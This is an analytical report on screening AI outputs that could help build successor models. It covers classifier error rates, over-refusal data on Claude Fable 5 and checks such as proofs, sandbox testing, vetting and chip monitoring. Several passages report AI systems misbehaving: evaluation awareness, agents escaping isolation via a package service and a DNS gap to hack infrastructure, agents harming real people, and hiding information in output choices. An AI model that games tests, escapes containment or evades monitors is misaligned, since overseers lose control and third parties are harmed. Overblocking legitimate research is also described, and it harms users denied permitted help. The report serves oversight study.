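Most people who ask an AI system about machine learning have no dangerous purpose, so a screen for AI development will interrupt some legitimate work. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, as in the earlier example, only one in 12 flags from a screen with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate will be correct.

With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the number of false flags per catch is

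f × (1 − b) ÷ (r × b)

In this example it is about 11. The operator can change it by moving the threshold, as this table of invented but plausible rates shows.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1% | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |

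Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 catches 30 more dangerous requests and flags 900 more harmless ones, or 30 for each extra dangerous request caught. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches only eight more dangerous requests and flags another 9,000 harmless ones, or more than 1,100 for each.

The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 requests in the million were dangerous, the screen in the middle row would catch nine of them and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 111 for each dangerous request caught. Nobody has published a base rate for AI development, and any figure would depend on how much added capability counts as dangerous.

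### Who gets the flags

Anthropic estimates that its silent screen flags 0.03% of all traffic, but the rate could be much higher for people whose work resembles what the screen is meant to catch. If machine-learning research made up 1% of traffic, which is only an assumption, and received all the flags, the screen would flag 3% of that research.

A 3% flag rate per request can also mean a much higher rate per project. If a project takes 100 requests and each has an independent 3% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. In practice the flags would cluster, because the requests in a project tend to resemble each other, so the screen would flag a few projects constantly and many not at all.

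In outside tests of Claude Fable 5 in June, refusals barely changed the model's overall score but sharply lowered its score on one benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways. In one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other, every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

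### The loss from a weaker answer

The GPQA result also shows that a fallback is much milder than a refusal. Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions that Fable 5 had refused, adding nearly 38 percentage points to the score.

The weaker model is a worse substitute on harder work. Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks with checkable outcomes. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, while Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on its own. The five-point drop may overstate or understate the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

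Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 avoids that problem because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic published scores for both in September. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on the Terminal-Bench coding tasks. The cybersecurity safeguards caused that loss, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

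No such comparison exists for the screen on AI development, but general programming scores allow a rough estimate. On SWE-bench Pro, the full model scored 11.1 points higher than Opus 4.8. If the gap is the same for machine learning and the screen diverts 3% of a researcher's tasks, the researcher's success rate falls by about a third of a point, or one extra failure in 300 tasks. If it diverts 30% of a team's tasks, the team's rate falls by 3.3 points, or one extra failure in 30. These figures leave out the time people spend rewording requests, switching models and checking which model answered.

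### Researchers who were flagged or stayed away

Reports from individual researchers are few and hard to check. One user asked Fable 5 to find and fix possible mathematical errors in a published machine-learning paper, and the system switched to Opus 4.8. The user thought the work was still good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification. Futurism quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the filters were already catching its work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). SemiAnalysis wrote this when the screen for AI development apparently did not yet notify users, so it is unclear how the firm could tell, or whether a different classifier was responsible.

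Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about medical research. In posts that Goldman quotes, he imagined the model refusing to help with AI for cancer and becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI side of work on Alzheimer's disease. He was predicting the policy's effects and didn't report an actual refusal. But the hospital's tumour program shows how a refusal could happen, because its training code is nearly the same as a language model's.

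Safety research is even closer to the boundary because it uses much the same code as work on making models more capable. Safety researchers often train models, change their training data, or study their internal workings (interpretability). By the day after Fable 5's release, one safety researcher had asked many friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the silent screen. Almost none of them could tell, and they were very hesitant to use the model at all.

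Avoidance of this kind can easily do more harm than the flags. If 3% of a researcher's Fable 5 requests are diverted to Opus 4.8, the researcher loses Fable 5's advantage on 3% of the work. A researcher who switches to Opus 4.8 entirely loses it on all of the work, about 33 times as much. On these assumptions, avoidance does more harm than the screen once more than about 3% of researchers stay away from Fable 5.

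This is a further argument for making the screen visible, even if it causes more false positives. If visibility doubled the share of diverted requests from 3% to 6% but brought back 10% of researchers who had been avoiding the model, research as a whole would benefit.

### The August update to the biology screen

Anthropic's biology screen is the best evidence of how broadly a first version can block and how far a developer can then narrow it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most would be harmless. A more precise screen would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin reports that some users' harmless sessions stopped mid-task during this period, and that the overblocking became a running joke.

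To narrow the screen, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors get more help with clinical work.

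The size of the drop limits how precise the first version could have been. If it produced 1,000 fallbacks, the new version would produce about 150 on the same requests. Anthropic evidently considers nearly all of the other 850 safe to answer, so at most about 15% of the original flags were on content it still wants to block. Some of the remaining 150 are also false positives, because the company has kept part of its safety margin.

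An 85% reduction is an improvement only if recall held up. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but much less informative than a measured recall rate.

A similar rewrite would probably not help machine-learning researchers as much. The update mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, whose questions are easy to distinguish from those of someone building a weapon. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic plans to serve professional biologists through access for vetted users. In AI development, nearly everyone who triggers the screen is a professional or an advanced student, like the biologists the update left out.

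Anthropic could still probably block less legitimate work by making a few easy changes, such as writing explicit exceptions for coursework, repairs like the data-loader fix, and interpretability studies on small models. Each exception would have to be based on something visible in the text, so there couldn't be one for people who merely intend to use their training code safely.

### Help that Anthropic keeps for itself

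Many critics objected more to the screen's intended effect than to mistaken flags. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that Anthropic's own researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on new models, while the screen denies other developers the same help.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert described the policy as a mix of reasonable safety measures and quietly introduced tactics for entrenching Anthropic's market position. He did not dispute the company's right to screen for cyberattacks or biology, but asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too. Anthropic adopted one the next day, but this did not address his broader argument that no private company will or should have sole control of a technology this powerful, and that an open ecosystem of models is safer.

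Andrew Ng, who used to work at Google Brain, also raised the issue of fairness in *Open platforms beat power plays* (Ng, 2026). He pointed out that the whole industry, Anthropic included, grew out of research that others published freely, above all Google's paper on transformers. He compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding customers to use its tools to write competing software.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, thinks the policy also restricts the wrong people for its stated purpose. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard proposed that the company with the best model bar its own staff from using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. Rivals would then catch up while the frontier stopped advancing. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he argues that a company that does should start by restricting its own researchers.

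His proposal probably wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. A rival that used the best model to catch up could build a better one. The ban would then apply to that rival, and a third company could overtake it the same way. But he is right that a screen on customers does nothing to slow the developer that operates it.

This could widen a lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model doubles the pace of its owner's research, roughly the overall speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic, while the fallback model raises a rival's pace by 50%. After a year, the owner has done two years of work at the old pace and the rival has done a year and a half, so the owner's lead has grown by six months of work. It will keep growing as long as each new model speeds up research more than its fallback does.

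The main reply to these critics is that somebody always decides who may use a dangerous capability. Releasing the model with no limits would also have been Anthropic's decision. The US government made a different decision three days after the release, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Ng saw that order as an even greater display of power than Anthropic's.

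Mowshowitz defends the restriction because he thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some of those reasons are competitive. Companies often refuse to help their rivals, and people rarely object. The defence is weaker if only a few companies have a tool that everyone in the field needs.

Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who take fewer precautions. This fits with an essay it published five days before the release, which favoured having an option to slow or pause frontier AI. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic wanted any slowdown to be coordinated worldwide, because a company that stopped alone would let the "least cautious" catch up. On that view, it makes sense for a careful developer to continue while withholding help from the others.

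A company that only wanted to protect its lead would adopt the same policy, so the policy is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives. Transformer's article concludes that motives shouldn't matter much, and that the important question is who gets to make such decisions. It offers no ready alternative, since a government that forced companies to sell to their competitors would cause problems too.

Even if the aim is sincere, screening by topic is a crude way to pursue it, because a request for training code shows little about how careful the sender is. Such a screen may do more harm to a university group with excellent safety practices but no comparable alternative than to a reckless but wealthy developer with its own engineers and models.

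### When the same help is available elsewhere

Blocking an answer achieves little if the user can get an equally good one from another model. The clearest substitutes are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who runs a downloaded model can remove any screen that came with it, and no company can see the requests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match the best public proprietary ones on a combined index of benchmark scores. Several major open-weight releases were two to six months behind when they came out. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

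Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, and its weights came out on November 4, so the June screen had protected Fable 5's general level of ability for at most 148 days. That includes the weeks in June when only the trusted organisations could use the model.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can't tune their models to tests they haven't seen. The lag on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar research problems. None of these estimates directly measures how well a model helps someone build another model. Running the largest open-weight models also requires expensive hardware.

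Sometimes there may be no lag, because a rival's proprietary model is already as good. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled without a fallback, slightly more than Fable 5 did. If OpenAI doesn't screen for AI development, a customer whom Anthropic turned away in June could have switched to OpenAI the same day.

Suppose there is no such rival, and a developer has to wait five months for an open-weight equivalent. At the invented speeds from before, the developer does seven and a half months of old-pace work in that time instead of ten. Making up the difference with the better model takes about another five weeks. A customer with few chips would gain less from the better model, so the delay would be shorter.

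The screen may also affect how soon substitutes arrive. Ng expects restrictions like Anthropic's to push businesses and governments towards open models, and Lambert reported that the policy had motivated the open-model builders he knows. Neither gives evidence that it has sped up a particular model. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could matter more. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude, and if that explains part of Kimi's progress, better protection against distillation would make everyone who depends on open-weight models wait longer for substitutes.

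### When the benefit would exceed the cost

The numbers from the start of the section give a simple test. Let H be the harm that one dangerous output would do, c the cost of one false flag, and s the share of the harm that blocking actually prevents, given what the user can get elsewhere. Counting only false flags as a cost, the screen is worthwhile if

s × H > c × (false flags per catch)

With 11 false flags per catch and s at 10%, H must exceed about 110 times c. If a false flag wastes half an hour of a researcher's time, the dangerous output would have to do more harm than losing about 55 hours of work. An output that seriously helped a careless company build a dangerous system would do far more harm than that. Even if recall were only 10%, the threshold would be about 500 hours, which is still low.

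So false flags alone are a weak argument against screening, as long as some requests really are dangerous and s is clearly above zero. The second condition is more doubtful. For a large developer with its own strong models, s may be close to zero, and then no value of H is large enough to justify screening. The value of s would be highest for a developer that has plenty of chips and money but weak models, and can't get comparable help from another company. Such developers may exist, though a few months later they can use an open-weight model instead.

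A short delay also helps only if somebody uses the time well. According to Transformer's article, some people think a larger lead would make a pause more likely, and that the leader could use its computing power during the pause to make AI safer. But Anthropic has said it won't pause alone, so it might just spend the extra months building its next model.

The formula also leaves out both the researchers who avoid the model and the growing advantage of the company that runs the screen. These effects aren't proportional to the number of flags, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't necessarily reduce them. Slower safety research could cancel the screen's benefit. If a screen delays both a careless developer and safety research by five weeks, people will know no more about controlling the developer's model when it arrives than they would have without the screen.

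## What can be checked besides the output itself?

An operator who can't judge an output by reading it can restrict the output's form, test what it builds, vet the person who receives it, have someone monitor the chips a successor would need, or keep the relevant knowledge out of the system from the start. Developers already vet users and filter training data to guard against weapons and cyberattacks, according to GovAI's August survey. The table shows roughly how far each check would cover the three routes to a successor.

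| Check | A user asks for the material | The system hides it in other work | Harmless pieces add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted form | Only if the form rules out AI work | Mostly | Partly |
| Small-scale test | Partly | Partly | Only if someone tests the pieces together |
| Vetted access | Partly | No | No |
| Monitoring of chips | If the successor needs a large training run | Same | Same |
| Removal of knowledge | Partly | Partly | Partly |

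### Answers that a machine can check

The Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims for AI that delivers its work with a mathematical proof that the work meets a specification. For a power grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a rule, such as that no line may carry more than its rated load. The AI would propose a control program and a proof that, in the model, the program never breaks the rule. A small conventional program would then check the proof step by step and reject it if it was faulty, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

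For a successor screen, the narrow form matters more than the proof. A table of switch settings is useless to someone who wants to train a language model, and it has little room for hidden material. If 1,024 tables are equally good, the system can hide 10 bits of information in its choice among them (2^10 = 1,024). The operator could prevent this by accepting only the first valid table in numerical order, although proving that a table is the first may take much more work.

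Limiting outputs to a narrow form protects much less if people can ask about AI. Suppose a system may answer only yes or no, and a customer has 1,773 candidate architectures, the number of experiments ASI-Arch ran. The customer asks whether the best one is in the first half of the list, then keeps halving the part that contains it. If the system can answer correctly, the customer finds the best architecture after 11 answers, or 11 bits of output, without running 1,773 experiments.

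Proofs have a similar gap. AlphaEvolve's kernel rule could come with a valid proof that the kernel still multiplies matrices correctly, and the checker would rightly pass it. A limited programming language does somewhat better, because if it has no loops and caps the number of operations, programs can be checked exactly despite Rice's theorem, and nobody can write a complete training program in it. But customers could still request small components and assemble them elsewhere, and the hospital couldn't get its tumour program at all. Restricted forms therefore suit systems with one well-defined job, such as running a grid, much better than general assistants.

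### Building the artifact and testing it

The operator can also build the artifact on machines with no outside connection and compare the result with the best public alternative. This works fairly well for small datasets and scaffolds, which can be tested whole. For an architecture or a training recipe, the operator can usually test only a small version, which may not show gains that appear at large scale.

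Even small tests take too much compute to run on every output. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of about 65 H100-hours each. At that rate, testing 1,000 outputs a day would occupy about 2,700 H100s around the clock, so a screen that uses less compute would have to select which outputs to test.

Tests can reveal hidden material only if the tester looks for the right behaviour, and a routine that waits for a particular trigger may do nothing during the test. Outputs that are harmless alone but harmful together are even harder to test for. Twenty earlier outputs make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size, and the tester doesn't know which of them somebody will eventually put together.

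Capable models may also behave differently if they think they are being tested. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour during testing will continue afterwards. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

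How much this matters depends on the artifact. A newly trained model with 150 million parameters can't detect that it is being tested, so its scores are as trustworthy as any other measurement. Scores for a new scaffold around a leading model may be less trustworthy, because the leading model may detect the test and behave differently.

Isolation can also fail, as several incidents in 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. They compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents did this by writing files to an internal service for software packages, which they used as a message board and to reach the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026),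 a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures.

A second escape in September was much smaller. An agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours.

AISI also had an incident after it gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to match the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI then made, including tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. Anyone testing a scaffold must also decide whether to allow internet access. A web-browsing agent will look weaker than it is without access, but it may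 do harm during the test if the access is live. A recorded copy of part of the web would be a reasonable compromise, though a capable model might also notice that it is using a copy.

### Vetting the person

A provider can check who is requesting the output and give more help to users it has verified. OpenAI does this through Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for the life sciences. Anthropic lets organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for its less restricted Mythos models.

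Vetting users could make a screen much more accurate. The screen described earlier catches 90 of the 100 dangerous requests in a million and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones. If vetted researchers account for 800 of those false flags and can skip the screen, about 200 remain, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 31%. But anyone dangerous who passes the vetting also skips the screen. If 20 of the 100 dangerous requests came from vetted people, the screen would catch 72 instead of 90.

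As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have a public programme of this kind for machine-learning research. OpenAI's searches for misuse after release also don't seem to cover such research. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company searches across accounts for users connected with cyberattacks, biological weapons, distillation and misbehaviour by the models, but the report doesn't mention AI development in general.

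One reason may be that it is unclear what the vetting should establish. A biologist can point to a laboratory with safety officers and a legitimate need for dangerous material. Machine learning has no comparable credentials, and excellent facilities make an applicant more dangerous in one respect, because only someone with many chips can train a frontier model. A provider could reasonably give full help to a student with two graphics cards, but the student could later rent more chips or join a company that has them.

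The provider would also be vetting its own competitors, and it would gain commercially by rejecting them. An independent body could decide more fairly, but it would still need a way to tell a careful developer from a reckless one, since both may have good researchers and a plausible safety policy.

Vetting does nothing to block the other two routes. An honest, vetted researcher would be as likely as anyone else to receive hidden material, and the teams whose individually harmless improvements add up to a successor would probably all pass.

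### Watching the computing power

Monitoring chips has an advantage over the other checks because it applies however the builder got the design. A large training run looks much the same to an inspector whether the design came openly from an AI, was hidden in other work, or developed through a year of small improvements.

MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of training above 10^22 operations and ban it above 10^24. About 250 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in three months, and they would cost roughly $8 million at 2025 prices. A medium-sized company could easily afford that, though most individuals could not, so inspectors would have to look beyond the largest data centres. Governments, cloud companies and chip makers would have to do this, because an AI provider can't inspect chips that its customers keep elsewhere.

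Some successors need very little training. Training s1 took about seven H100-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine required no training. Both started from models that others had trained at great expense, so chip monitoring is most effective before strong models become available to download.

The limits would also have to fall over time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today will take about 10^22 in a little over four years.

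Limiting chips may not prevent AI systems from rapidly improving AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider whether AI systems could compress years of AI progress into months by improving software alone, and find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this. The limited data suggest that a shortage would prevent it if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, much of the progress could happen on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Either way, anyone applying the results to a large new model would still need the chips to train it.

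### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the system never learns it. Unlike a classifier, this protection remains after the developer publishes the model's weights. It also works against hidden material, because a system can't hide a technique in its output if it hasn't learned the technique and can't derive it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Presumably the rest came from better programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

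Knowledge of AI development would probably be even harder to remove than knowledge of hacking. Much of hacking has its own literature, but machine learning shares its mathematics with statistics and physics, and its code with scientific computing. A developer could leave out papers on transformers and training recipes, and the system could still understand most of the mathematics and code behind them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent code needed even less specialist knowledge.

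Users can also supply knowledge the model lacks. Someone could paste a paper on training methods into a request and ask for improvements, and a model with strong general reasoning might do this quite well. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material.

Removing knowledge of machine learning from a model works best when the developer keeps little other knowledge in it. A model trained only on protein structures, for example, can't write instructions for training an AI system. But a general assistant that knew nothing about machine learning would be much less useful, and it couldn't help with the safety research that Bengio and colleagues want from Scientist AI.

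### When a laboratory builds its own successor

The checks so far mostly concern what customers receive, but the people best placed to build a successor work inside the AI companies and use the companies' models to do it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, describes each generation of AI systems at leading companies as contributing to the next. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that the share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

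A screen like the one on Fable 5 would make no sense here, because it would block the work that the company wants done. The main risk is instead that a model shapes its successor in ways nobody asked for. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later systems, and that people who take less part in the research may lose the expertise to notice.

In 2024, a group of scientists suggested that no AI should improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval requires. A manager who approves a week of work by hundreds of agents after reading a summary may formally satisfy the rule even though no person has examined the data or the code.

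Alan Chan, the paper's lead author, was blunter at a briefing in Washington on September 29. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that models inside the laboratories haven't necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Speaking for himself, he said he thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, but he didn't name one. The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, focuses on how little outsiders can see. It argues that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report.

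The companies' own disclosures partly support Chan. Anthropic acknowledged in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. OpenAI deliberately ran the models that broke into Hugging Face with reduced safeguards, because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. The incidents are good evidence that internal models can run with weaker protection than public ones, but they are much poorer evidence of how companies supervise models that write training code.

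OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out a more systematic approach. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model can't move to the next stage until a safety review has assessed both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 describes the stages in detail:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and monitors everything it writes. The company doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage. After an order to stop, a central system halts a job's output within 35 seconds.
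- **Internal deployment:** Employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past programming work. It applies the same cyber and biology classifiers as in the public product, and by default an automatic reviewer sends risky actions back to the employee.
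- **External deployment:** OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes a system card.

The review before internal deployment matters most for successor systems, because from then on the model can affect the code OpenAI uses to build its next one. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. But the review assesses the model as a whole, and the classifiers that come with it cover weapons and hacking. The Japanese account describes no separate check on the data or training code that one model contributes to another. The automatic reviewer might stop an agent from deleting a database, but a subtly bad choice of training examples wouldn't look risky.

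OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for a training run could include where the data came from, which models wrote it and who examined it. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

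Any review of this kind also has to keep up with the research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r, which compares how fast better AI increases research capacity with how fast further progress gets harder. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI research became fully automatic, r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it down, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. As much progress would then happen during a five-week safety review as happens in a year today. The estimates rest on little data and a simplified model, but they suggest that companies should decide in advance when a review can halt the work.

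Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how they oversee it, and how they decide to use internal systems more widely. GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also suggests embedded auditors, a limit on how fast capabilities advance, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments.

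Outside auditors have already started working inside OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring this way. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information. Redaction could hide a good deal, as it did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.
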